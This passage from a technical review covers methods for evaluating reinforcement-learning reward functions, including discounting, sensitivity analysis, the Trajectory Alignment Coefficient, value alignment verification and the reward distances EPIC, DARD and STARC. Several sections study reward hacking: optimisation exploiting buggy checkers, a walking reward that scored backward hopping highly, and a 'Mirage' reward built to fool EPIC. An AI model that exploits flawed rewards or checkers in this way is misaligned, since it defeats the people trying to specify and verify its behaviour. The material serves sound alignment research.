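|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds | 46 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 0.999 | 3.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

How quickly future rewards lose value depends on the length of a step as much as on γ. Most of the ten driving papers used a γ of 0.99, but their steps lasted from 33 milliseconds to two seconds. A reward therefore fell to 10% of its value after 7.6 seconds in the racing game and after 7.6 minutes in one of the other papers. The function for Town B used 0.9 with 0.1-second steps, so a reward seven seconds ahead had almost no value, although a one-kilometre trip could last six minutes.

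Discounting can reverse how a reward function ranks two outcomes. Suppose a car trip takes 100 seconds, or 1,000 steps, with 10 points for arriving and a fuel penalty of 0.001 points per step. Without discounting, the trip returns 10 − 1 = 9. With γ = 0.99, the 10 points shrink to 0.0004 because they come at the end, while the fuel penalty still totals about 0.1 because much of it comes early. The trip's return is now negative, so the function ranks it below leaving the car parked.

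An evaluator should first find out what the discount factor is for. Knox distinguishes the task's discount factor, which determines how the reward function ranks policies, from the one a learning algorithm uses to keep training stable. For tasks that end, Knox advises against discounting in the task itself. Knox and colleagues followed this advice in their audit and left out the discount factors that nearly all the papers had used. An algorithm that discounts future reward too heavily can still produce bad behaviour, but that is a problem with the training, not the reward function.

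### How much the exact weights matter

Designers rarely know the right weights. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that weights for driving are hard to tune by hand because there are no intuitive guidelines for balancing the objectives. It also describes ranking the objectives strictly by importance, which needs no weights but can't treat two objectives as equally important. A strict ranking with safety first would also keep the car parked, since any trip carries some risk.

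Sensitivity analysis shows how precise the weights have to be. The evaluator varies them and notes where the best decision changes. Suppose there are three options for a trip that is worth 10 points on arrival:

- Drive fast, which takes 15 minutes and has a crash risk of 1 in 5,000.
- Drive slowly, which takes 20 minutes and has a crash risk of 1 in 10,000.
- Stay parked, which scores 0.

If the reward function deducts 0.1 points per minute, driving slowly loses an extra 0.5 points but reduces the risk of a crash by 1 in 10,000. Driving slowly is therefore better than driving faster once a crash loses more than 5,000 points compared with a completed trip. The slow trip is worth 8 points before accounting for the risk of a crash, so parking becomes better once that loss exceeds 80,000 points. Doubling the deduction per minute changes these thresholds to 10,000 and 60,000 points.

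| Cost of a crash | Best option at 0.1 points per minute | Best option at 0.2 points per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5,000 | Fast | Fast |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | Slow | Fast |
| 10,000 to 60,000 | Slow | Slow |
| 60,000 to 80,000 | Slow | Parked |
| Above 80,000 | Parked | Parked |

If stakeholders' answers put the cost of a crash anywhere between 10,000 and 60,000, the decision is the same, so there is little point in arguing about the exact figure. If the answers cluster around 5,000, it is worth asking more questions. However, the analysis covers only the options the evaluator has listed. A learning algorithm can choose any speed in between, so a small change in the weights might still shift its behaviour slightly.

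Shi and Knox's method for fitting weights produces the kind of range that this analysis needs. A program generates pairs of trajectories, and a person picks the one they would rather have from each pair. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining combinations of weights, leaving a range that fits every answer so far. The evaluator can stop once the best decision is the same across that range. The program saves time by skipping any question whose answer is already implied by earlier replies, but this means that a careless answer goes unnoticed. The repeated questions in Keeney's interviews would have caught it.

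### Whether people can tell what a function encourages

All these tests involve calculation, but many stakeholders will only read the function or hear it described. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested how well people without AI expertise can interpret a reward function by reading it. They showed 15 people a table of rewards for a simple robot or a self-driving car and asked which of three videos matched it. The same people did this for goals, which were lists of facts that should be true at the end. With three tasks, each format received 45 answers.

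People chose the right video 91% of the time for rewards and 93% for goals, a difference of one answer. Guessing would have given 33%. Most people still found goals easier and more intuitive.

Rani and colleagues asked another 15 people to write the specification for a behaviour they saw in a video. 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions. The usual mistake was to list something that was true only in the middle of the video, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. When new videos made such changes clearer, five more people got 73% of the goals and 67% of the reward functions right. In the main study, writing rewards took about 80% longer than writing goals and felt like more work.

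These results look much better than those of Booth and colleagues, whose experienced participants mostly submitted reward functions whose best policy was wrong. Differences between the tasks explain some of the gap. Rani and colleagues used small problems with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no chance events, and they call their findings preliminary. More importantly, their readers only had to recognise the right behaviour among three options. The participant whose function made an agent drink forever had probably never pictured an agent doing that. Someone might have noticed the problem if they had to choose between a video of that agent and a video of one that walked to the food.

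Stakeholders can therefore probably help to check a simple function if the evaluator shows them specific behaviours to choose from, including some bad ones. It also helps if the return has a plain meaning. In Knox's example, the reward is −1 per step until the goal, so the return is the negative of the time taken. If the reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. A sum of speed, steering angle and lane position has no such plain meaning.

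### Finding trajectories that nobody thought of

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a function is aligned, because they cover only the trajectories that someone thought to include. With a crash return of −1,995, the driving example passes the ordering test and requires 2,000 km per collision. Suppose the designer then subtracts 1 point for every second of waiting, and a fallen tree blocks the only road. Waiting more than about 33 minutes now scores worse than driving into the tree, but comparing only a parked car, a crash and a successful trip wouldn't reveal this.

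*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) describes this kind of failure and suggests looking for it with a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. The designer describes the car, the road and the rewards in the model, then states a rule, such as that the rewards for comfort and progress must never make up for the penalty while the car is dangerously close to an obstacle. If the rule can be broken, the program returns a sequence of events that breaks it, so the designer doesn't have to think of one.

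The main obstacle is the number of states. Gu found that an exhaustive search in an earlier version of the tool took exponentially more computing time as the drive got longer. The paper's experiments cover a single left turn at an intersection, and the model has to approximate continuous quantities with whole numbers. Such a test can catch some errors in a reward function, but it doesn't come close to checking the function for driving across a whole city.

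Random testing can't guarantee finding every error, but it can handle larger problems. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies it to language models that earn a reward whenever a program, called a checker, accepts their answer. In controlled tests on mathematics, code and structured commands to other software, realistic bugs made checkers accept whole groups of wrong answers, and optimisation then exploited those bugs. The paper recommends fuzzing the checker before training, which means feeding it many generated answers to find ones it handles wrongly. It also recommends running a lenient and a strict version of the checker side by side and inspecting the answers they disagree on.

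An evaluator could do the same with two candidate driving rewards by generating thousands of imaginary trips and showing people the pairs that the candidates rank differently. This would turn up trips that nobody had thought of, but it would miss flaws that both candidates share. For example, if neither has a term for comfort, they will never rank two trips differently because of comfort.

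## Scoring how well a reward function matches stakeholder rankings

Testing one pair of trajectories shows only whether a reward function ranks that pair correctly. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which scores a reward function on many pairs at once. A stakeholder ranks a set of trajectories or lotteries, the evaluator ranks the same set by expected return under the reward function, and TAC measures how closely the two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. TAC doesn't require training a policy or knowing the right reward function in advance.

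### The formula and the driving example

TAC applies a standard statistic, Kendall's tau-b, to every pair that the stakeholder compared:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of pairs that the stakeholder and the function put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number that tie under the function but not for the stakeholder.
- Y₀ is the number that tie for the stakeholder but not under the function.

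Without ties, the score is (P − Q) divided by the number of pairs. A score of 0 then means agreement on half the pairs, and 0.5 means agreement on three quarters. The stakeholder can give a partial ranking instead of comparing every pair.

The driving example has four options: a safe arrival, the parked car, the gamble with a 10% chance of a crash, and a certain crash. The function ranks five of the six pairs correctly but wrongly puts the gamble above the parked car, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

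The score changes only when two options tie or swap places. Changing the crash value from −50 to −89 or to −1 leaves the score at 0.67. At exactly −90, the gamble and the parked car tie, so P = 5, X₀ = 1 and the score is 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91. At −91 the score reaches 1, although the function still ranks driving above parking at any crash risk below 9.9%. To test whether a function is cautious enough, the evaluator has to include lotteries with risks close to the highest the stakeholder would accept.

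### Why the starting point matters

Because potential-based shaping preserves the order of lotteries that share a distribution of starting states, it also leaves TAC unchanged if every compared pair shares one. The proof by Muslimani and colleagues is short. Over an endless trajectory, shaping adds:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the potential of the first state. For two lotteries A and B, the gap between their expected returns therefore becomes:

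new gap = old gap − (mean potential at A's start − mean potential at B's start)

If both start in the same way, the bracket is zero and the order stays the same. If they don't, some potential will make the bracket larger than the old gap and reverse the order. Suppose a trip from a garage returns 10 and a trip from a motorway services returns 8. A potential of 5 at the garage and 0 at the services changes the returns to 5 and 8. A designer who added this potential to speed up learning would lower the score without changing how the function ranks trips that start from the same place.

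In tasks that end, the cancellation also requires a potential of zero at the end states.

### Which trajectories to rank, and how many

A function's score depends on which trajectories are compared. If 95 of 100 pairs compare a safe arrival with a crash, a function can get the other five wrong and still score 0.90. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing different kinds of trajectories. They partially trained agents in Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world with food and water, and took four trajectories each from runs with low, medium and high scores on the task metric.

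To see whether 12 trajectories were enough, they scored 54 reward functions on samples of different sizes and on a set of 1,200. They repeated each sample 50 times and used the task metric in place of a human ranking.

| Trajectories ranked | Mean correlation with the scores from 1,200 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
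| 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

These are Kendall correlations, so 0.83 means that a sample of 12 trajectories put about 91% of pairs of functions in the same order as the full set. That is good for a small sample, but all the trajectories came from a layout with food and water in adjacent corners, where many flawed functions look sound. Ranking more trajectories from that layout, even 1,200, could miss the same flaws.

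The score also depends on which agents produce the trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on 500 trajectories from training a policy on the reference reward. That training doesn't push the policy toward loopholes in some other function, so the trajectories may not contain any. Adding runs from policies trained on the candidate function would fill that gap, but would require the training that TAC otherwise avoids. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) likewise scores learned rewards against the environment's own reward on trajectories encountered during training. Its method, R4, scored highest of five on two of three tasks (0.72 and 0.63), but on the third it scored 0.60, while the best method scored 0.88.

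Random error is easy to estimate when the judgments are independent. If a function agrees with 80% of them, its score is 0.6, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.40 for 15 judgments, ±0.16 for 100 and ±0.08 for 400. Judgments taken from one ranking aren't independent, because misjudging a single trajectory can affect every pair that includes it. With twelve trajectories, that is 11 of the 66 pairs.

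*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how many judgments TAC needs to be useful. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions for a racing game, and the system trained agents only on the five with the highest TAC. A vision-language model judged the trained agents in pairs, and those judgments fed into the next round's scores. The researchers then took random subsets of the 400 judgments from all the runs and checked how well scores based on them predicted which of two trained agents the vision-language model preferred. The predictions were comfortably better than chance only with about 100 judgments. No run had collected more than 40, so the researchers concluded that the filter had probably helped very little. Even more than 100 may be needed, because the judgments used to calculate the scores were among those being predicted.

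### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose between reward functions. They showed 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of functions for Hungry-Thirsty, along with video clips of 12 trajectories and an expert's ranking of them. Every participant worked under three conditions: with the functions alone, with their TAC scores, and with the scores plus a chart of where the rankings differed. They defined the better function in each pair as the one whose trained agents did better on the task metric, averaged over three algorithms and many settings.

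Participants chose the better function 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% with both the score and the chart. Guessing would have given 50%. They also rated the work as less demanding with the score, giving it 1.96 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.19 without it. They took about half as long with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured time did not include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

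The researchers generated the ranking from the task metric instead of asking a human expert, and the same metric determined the right answers. The score therefore showed participants which function better matched the metric used to mark their choices. The differences between functions were also large. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger out of 200, compared with 30 to 52 for agents trained on the better one. The study shows that practitioners struggle to compare functions by reading them and will make good use of an accurate score. It didn't test whether a real person's ranking produces an accurate score, or whether TAC can separate two nearly equal functions.

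The second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgments and a harder task. Eleven other practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One researcher acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. After each change of weights, all participants saw the returns for both clips in every pair, and six also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained five agents on each final reward function and counted landings on the pad.

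The average success rate was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it. This difference was significant in a one-sided test for improvement (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. In the control group, one participant's agents nearly always landed and the other four participants' agents never did, so a second successful participant would have roughly doubled the group's average. Participants with the score reported a 30% lower workload, although they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the control group. Since everyone could see which pairs their function got wrong, the study mainly tested whether summarising that information in one number helps.

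The individual results also show how well TAC predicted success:

| TAC of the final function | Saw TAC while tuning | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

Scores below 0.5 always coincided with failure, and the three highest scores coincided with at least moderate success. Scores between 0.6 and 0.75 predicted success poorly. For example, Lunar Lander's standard reward function scored only 0.62, yet agents trained on it landed every time. The Kendall correlation between the two numeric columns is 0.51.

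One likely reason is that the expert also compared failures with each other, for example preferring a quick crash to one after a long hover that wasted fuel. A function loses points for disagreeing with the expert about these pairs, but the disagreement makes no difference to an agent that lands safely.

### Training a reward function on the score

Since tuning by hand took so much work even with TAC, Muslimani, Du and colleagues also trained reward functions to maximise it. Learning algorithms improve a function by making small changes and following the slope of the score, but TAC has no useful slope, because it stays constant until two options swap places. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, averages this quantity over all the judged pairs:

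y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and α sets its steepness. In the driving example, the person prefers the parked car to the gamble, but the parked car's return is 0 and the gamble's is 4. This pair contributes −0.38 when α = 0.1 and −0.999 when α = 1. As α grows, the contribution of each correctly ranked pair approaches 1 and that of each wrongly ranked pair approaches −1, so the average approaches TAC if there are no ties.

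The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so pairs that the function gets badly wrong have little effect on training. This helps when the person has made a mistake. In a small demonstration with four correct judgments and one false one, the false judgment soon stopped affecting training with Soft-TAC but kept distorting training with cross-entropy, the usual method. But a correct judgment also has little effect when the function badly violates it. If the function scores a crash far above a safe arrival, training on Soft-TAC alone may do little to correct it.

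As α approaches infinity, mistaken judgments provably don't change which reward function is best, provided that each judgment is more likely to be right than wrong and some function fits all the correct ones. The experiments used α = 1. In them, Soft-TAC did as well as cross-entropy or better. In Lunar Lander, agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearest gain was in Gran Turismo 7, where a function trained to favour fast driving cut the average lap from 277.7 seconds to 270.7. The two methods' functions had almost identical TAC scores, 0.97 and 0.965, but one rewarded progress along the track about 15 times as heavily.

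A function can score very well on the judgments it was fitted to and still be poor. The learned Lunar Lander functions had TAC scores of 0.80 to 0.88, well above the standard function's 0.62, but produced fewer landings. Their high scores were partly a result of fitting, because training used the expert's 148 judgments and stopped once TAC and related measures no longer improved. The problem is much worse with fewer judgments. If 15 judgments were decided by coin toss, a linear function with eight free weights could match them all, and so get a perfect TAC, about 60% of the time, according to a classical formula for counting the ways a linear function can sort a set of points.

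The evaluator should therefore keep some judgments back for the final score, all involving trajectories that played no part in the fitting. Setting aside random pairs isn't enough when pairs share trajectories. The fast-driving experiment took 1,429 judgments from only 56 trajectories, so each trajectory appeared in about 51 pairs, and almost any random split would leave the same trajectories on both sides. The same applies when people tune weights by hand while watching the score.

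### Equal scores, different harms

TAC counts every wrong pair equally. The table compares the original driving function with a second one that also scores 0.67.

| Option | Stakeholder's rank | Original function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Car stays parked | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| 90% arrival, 10% crash | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Crash | 4 | −50 | −50 |

The second function's only mistake is ranking the parked car above a safe arrival. A car trained on it would never go anywhere, which is useless but harms nobody. Staying parked is the right choice on a road where the best available policy crashes on one trip in ten, but a car trained on the original function would drive anyway. Training on the original function would lead to the right choice on a road where the car could learn to drive safely. The score of 0.67 doesn't capture these differences.

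One remedy is to weight each pair by the difference in value the stakeholder places on its two options. Suppose the stakeholder values arriving at 10, staying parked at 0 and a crash at −1,995, the figure for one collision every 2,000 km. The gamble is then worth −190.5. The original function's mistake loses 190.5 points per trip, and the second function's loses 10. With these weights, the scores become 0.94 and 0.997.

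The weighted scores now put the two functions in the right order, but both scores are very high because the easy pairs involving a guaranteed crash carry most of the weight. It seems better to report the plain score with a list of the pairs the function gets wrong and how serious each error would be. That requires indifference questions as well as a ranking, but only about those pairs.

How much a mistake matters also depends on whose values are used. Both user studies had a single source of preferences, and Muslimani and colleagues leave cases with several experts to future work. In the Gran Turismo experiments, people who knew the game agreed with each other on 78.5% of pairs about which agent raced better. A function that matched one of these people's judgments perfectly would therefore score only about 0.57 against another's. An evaluator who sees a score of 0.57 needs to know how much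 the stakeholders agree before concluding that the function is wrong.

### Whether to judge the whole ranking or only the top

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use TAC instead of training policies and measuring their performance for several reasons. Training takes a lot of resources in their environments, and finding a policy that is certain to be optimal is infeasible. A trained policy also shows only the behaviour that the reward function ranks highest, whereas TAC covers good, mediocre and bad trajectories. They also want to measure alignment itself, not how well an algorithm learns from the function. They note that the set of trajectories must be large and diverse.

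TAC gives no special weight to the top of the ranking, even though an optimiser looks for the trajectory ranked highest. Suppose a function puts 99 of 100 trajectories in the right order but ranks the worst one first. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong and scores 0.96, yet a successful optimiser would choose the worst trajectory. A function that ranks the best trajectory first and reverses all the others scores −0.96, but the optimiser would choose the best trajectory.

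Research on language models supports this concern. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows mathematically that errors in scoring the best responses do far more damage than errors in scoring the worst. When the best responses are scored wrongly, results can look acceptable while the model has changed only a little, then collapse as training moves it further from its starting point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that some errors do no harm, such as giving every response the same number of extra points. Errors matter when they favour the behaviours that optimisation selects. In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) cites several studies in which accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons was an imperfect guide to behaviour after training.

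In Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani, Du and colleagues trained reward functions to produce timid driving. These functions scored about −0.27, meaning they contradicted most of the judgments, yet the resulting cars collided about once per race, compared with 4.4 times under the standard reward. The training could change only two weights and couldn't make either negative, which may explain the poor fit. But changing those two weights was enough to change which behaviour earned the most reward.

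The rest of the ranking still matters when no policy can achieve the best trajectories, as on a road where crashing is unavoidable. It also matters when agents learn while doing real work, because their early mistakes have real consequences. To check both the full ranking and the top of it, an evaluator can calculate TAC for the whole set and then again for only the pairs that include a trajectory the function ranks highest. In the example with the misplaced worst trajectory, the pairs that include the trajectory the function ranks first would score −1.

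### A pass or fail instead of a score

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, focus on the top of the ranking. They call a policy exactly aligned in an environment if it is optimal under the person's reward function, and approximately aligned if its value from every state is within ε of the best achievable. They aim for a test that uses as few questions as possible and limits how often a bad policy passes or a good one fails.

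Their simplest tests assume that the machine maximises a weighted sum of features and that the person values the same features. Each judgment that trajectory A is better than trajectory B then becomes a condition on the machine's weights w′:

w′ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

Here Φ(A) and Φ(B) are the discounted feature totals of trajectories A and B, not potentials. A program removes every condition that the others already imply, and the machine passes if it meets all the remaining conditions.

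In the driving example, this can reduce six questions to two. If a function ranks arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above the gamble, it must also rank the other four pairs correctly. Both functions in the earlier table fail because each gets one of the two questions wrong. On these two questions alone, each would have a TAC of 0 instead of 0.67, so the four redundant pairs had inflated both scores.

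Brown and colleagues can allow for small errors by omitting questions whose two trajectories differ in value by less than ε. With ε = 20 and the stakeholder's values from above, the test would drop the choice between arriving and staying parked, which differ by only 10 points. The original function would still fail, but the second would pass even though the car would never leave the drive under it. So ε has to be smaller than the value of a trip.

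A pass-or-fail test can't show which of two failing functions is closer to what people want, so it gives a designer little help in improving one. Muslimani and colleagues make this criticism, and also object to defining alignment only by the best policy. One careless answer from a stakeholder can also make a sound function fail a strict test, whereas it would lower TAC only slightly. But a pass is easier to act on than a score of 0.8, and nobody has established what TAC a function needs before it is safe to use.

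Brown and colleagues tried their method in a driving simulator. When the judgments came from a known reward function, the best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of these needed only six questions, selected from 100 judgments. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's judgments was right 72% of the time.

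## Measuring the distance to a trusted reward function

TAC compares a reward function with a person's ranking. If someone already has a reward function they trust, an evaluator can compare the new function with it directly, over thousands of steps, without questioning anyone or training a policy. Researchers call the trusted function the reference reward, or the ground-truth reward.

### When a reference exists

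Benchmark builders have a reference reward function because they wrote it. They hide it, let a method learn a reward function from examples or comparisons, and measure how close the learned function is to the hidden one. Simulated stakeholders also have a reference, since a program has to generate their answers from some reward function.

Sometimes a reference exists but costs too much to use on every candidate, for instance if each value takes a long simulation. Gleave and colleagues suggest paying that cost once to fit a cheap copy, and then comparing the candidates with the copy. This works because their distance obeys the triangle inequality:

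D(candidate, original) ≤ D(candidate, copy) + D(copy, original)

If the copy is 0.05 from the original and a candidate is 0.10 from the copy, the candidate is at most 0.15 from the original.

Most designers have no reference. If a taxi firm had a driving reward that everyone trusted, it would have little reason to evaluate another one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that researchers who train language models on human feedback assume a true reward exists but can't access it, so they train a substitute. Gleave and colleagues suggest that evaluators without a reference could measure the distances between reward functions learned by different methods or from different data. They argue that a large cluster of similar functions is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at it. This agreement is weak evidence if the methods all learned from people who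 misread the same question.

A benchmark's reference reward function can also be wrong. The HumanoidBench reward for walking gave high scores to a robot that hopped backwards, so a learned function very close to that reward would share the flaw.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to ignore rescaling and potential-based shaping. It has three steps.

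1. Remove the shaping. For each step from state s to state s′ by action a, replace the reward with

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

   where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all independent of one another.
2. Calculate the Pearson correlation, ρ, between the two functions' new rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution.
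3. Convert the correlation to a distance: D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposites.

The first step works because a potential lowers the reward for every move out of a state by the same amount. The average reward for leaving that state falls by that amount too, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term for s′ cancels the other half of the shaping in the same way.

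For example, a van is either at its depot or at a customer's, and can stay or move at each step. Function A gives 4 points for each trip from the depot to the customer. Function B gives the most points for going back to the depot, so it seems to reward different behavior. The discount factor is 0.5, and all four transitions count equally.

| Move | A | B | A without shaping | B without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
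| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Depot to customer | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Customer to depot | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stay at the customer's | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | −1 |

Under A, the average reward is 2 for moves from the depot, 0 for moves from the customer's and 1 overall, so the new reward for a trip to the customer is 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. B is A doubled, plus shaping with a potential of −8 at the customer's. The correlation between the original columns for A and B is exactly 0, but removing the shaping leaves B as twice A, so the correlation becomes 1 and the distance is 0. Under both functions, the best plan is to shuttle back and forth.

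EPIC can also distinguish functions that lead to the same behavior in practice. Path and Cliff, the two grid-world functions that share a best route unless the agent slips, are 0.27 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85.

### What EPIC predicted in a maze

Gleave and colleagues first checked EPIC on a simple task in which a point moves along a line. For two equivalent functions, EPIC gave a distance below 0.001. Correlating the returns of whole episodes gave a distance of 0.56, because shaping distorts returns when episodes start in different places, as it does with TAC. A third method, which searches for the closest equivalent function, gave 0.58. That method took 31 hours to compare all the functions, while EPIC took less than two hours, or 17 seconds for a rougher estimate.

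They then measured how far several functions were from the true reward in the maze where a point has to get round a wall, using steps from random movement, an expert and a mixture of the two. For the last two columns, they trained new policies on each function and scored them on the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward function | EPIC, random steps | EPIC, expert steps | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
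|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to the true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned alongside a policy, from states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned alongside a policy, from states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

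Apart from Mirage, the functions fall into two groups. Those within 0.1 of the true reward led to good policies and those beyond 0.4 led to bad ones, even in the new maze. Within the good group, distance predicted performance poorly, since the function learned from comparisons was further from the true reward but did better in the new maze.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to defeat their own method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random movement seldom reaches that spot and the expert heads for the real goal instead, so Mirage looks nearly perfect on steps from either one. The mixture of random and expert movement reaches more of the maze and exposes the flaw. They conclude that the coverage distribution should include a broad range of plausible steps. This is sound advice, but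 it's hard to follow in an environment too large to explore.

### DARD: leave out moves that can't happen

EPIC's first step pairs up states at random, so it needs rewards for impossible moves, such as a robot jumping across a room. If a reward function comes from data, its values for such moves are close to arbitrary because the data contain nothing like them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which changes how EPIC removes the shaping:

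C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The evaluator needs a model of the environment to generate these states. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but they will usually be close together.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. The table gives distances from the true reward, measured over random actions.

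| Reward function | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward with shaping, but noise for impossible moves | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to rewards | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC put the function learned from comparisons closer to the true reward than the fitted one, although policies trained on the former did far worse. DARD ranked the two correctly, but their distances differed by only 0.014 while the returns differed by about 50 points, so the size of the failure could not have been predicted from the distances. Replacing the simulator with a learned model of the arm barely changed the results for random actions.

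DARD gives up some of EPIC's generality in return, because it assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment. EPIC deliberately includes impossible moves, since they may become possible in another environment. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works badly when neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot acts many times a second and earns more the closer it gets to a goal. The differences in reward are then smaller than the noise in the learned function.

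### STARC: guarantees in both directions

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison. Like EPIC, these distances ignore scale and potential-based shaping, but they also ignore how a function divides reward between outcomes that depend on chance. Suppose a traffic light is red or green with equal probability, whatever the car does. One reward function gives 10 points for green and 0 for red, and another gives 5 either way. Any given policy earns the same average reward under both functions, so they rank policies identically.

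One version, Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), removes both kinds of difference at once:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The average is over the states S′ that can follow s and a. V is the expected return under any fixed policy, such as acting at random. The evaluator divides each function's result by that result's overall size, then measures the distance between the two scaled results.

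Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance, d, limits how much damage the wrong function can do. Let R₁ be the reference and R₂ the candidate, and suppose R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the regret, the value lost under the reference reward when someone switches from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the difference in value between the best and worst policies, and U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, so some switch that is acceptable under R₂ loses at least that much. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. Any other distance with both bounds differs from theirs by at most constant factors.

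They argue that EPIC has neither guarantee. Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound, but it is relative to the size of the rewards, which can be far larger than the difference in return between the best and worst policies. Suppose two functions each give 1,000 points for a green light and −1,000 for a red one, but one gives 1 point for arriving and the other takes 1 point away. The points for the light average zero, so the two functions rank policies in opposite orders. But those points dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to zero. VAL averages them out, which leaves two opposite functions.

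They criticize DARD because nobody has proved a regret bound for it and because it still depends on the rewards for some impossible moves. They describe an environment that cycles through three states whatever the agent does. Two reward functions that give 0 for every possible move, and differ only on impossible ones, can have a positive DARD distance even though all policies are equally good under both.

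| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires information about the environment's dynamics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores rescaling and potential-based shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores how reward is divided between chance outcomes | No | No | Yes |
| Upper bound on regret | Yes, relative to the size of the rewards | None proved | Yes, relative to the range of returns |
| Lower bound on worst-case regret | No | No | Yes |

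STARC can have a lower bound only because it ties each distance to one environment. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can have such a bound in every environment, because if actions have no effect, nothing is ever lost. A STARC distance may therefore not hold when the environment changes. If the traffic light in the example turned green 90% of the time, the first function would give 9 points on average and the second would still give 5. They might then rank routes differently, and the earlier distance of zero would no longer apply.

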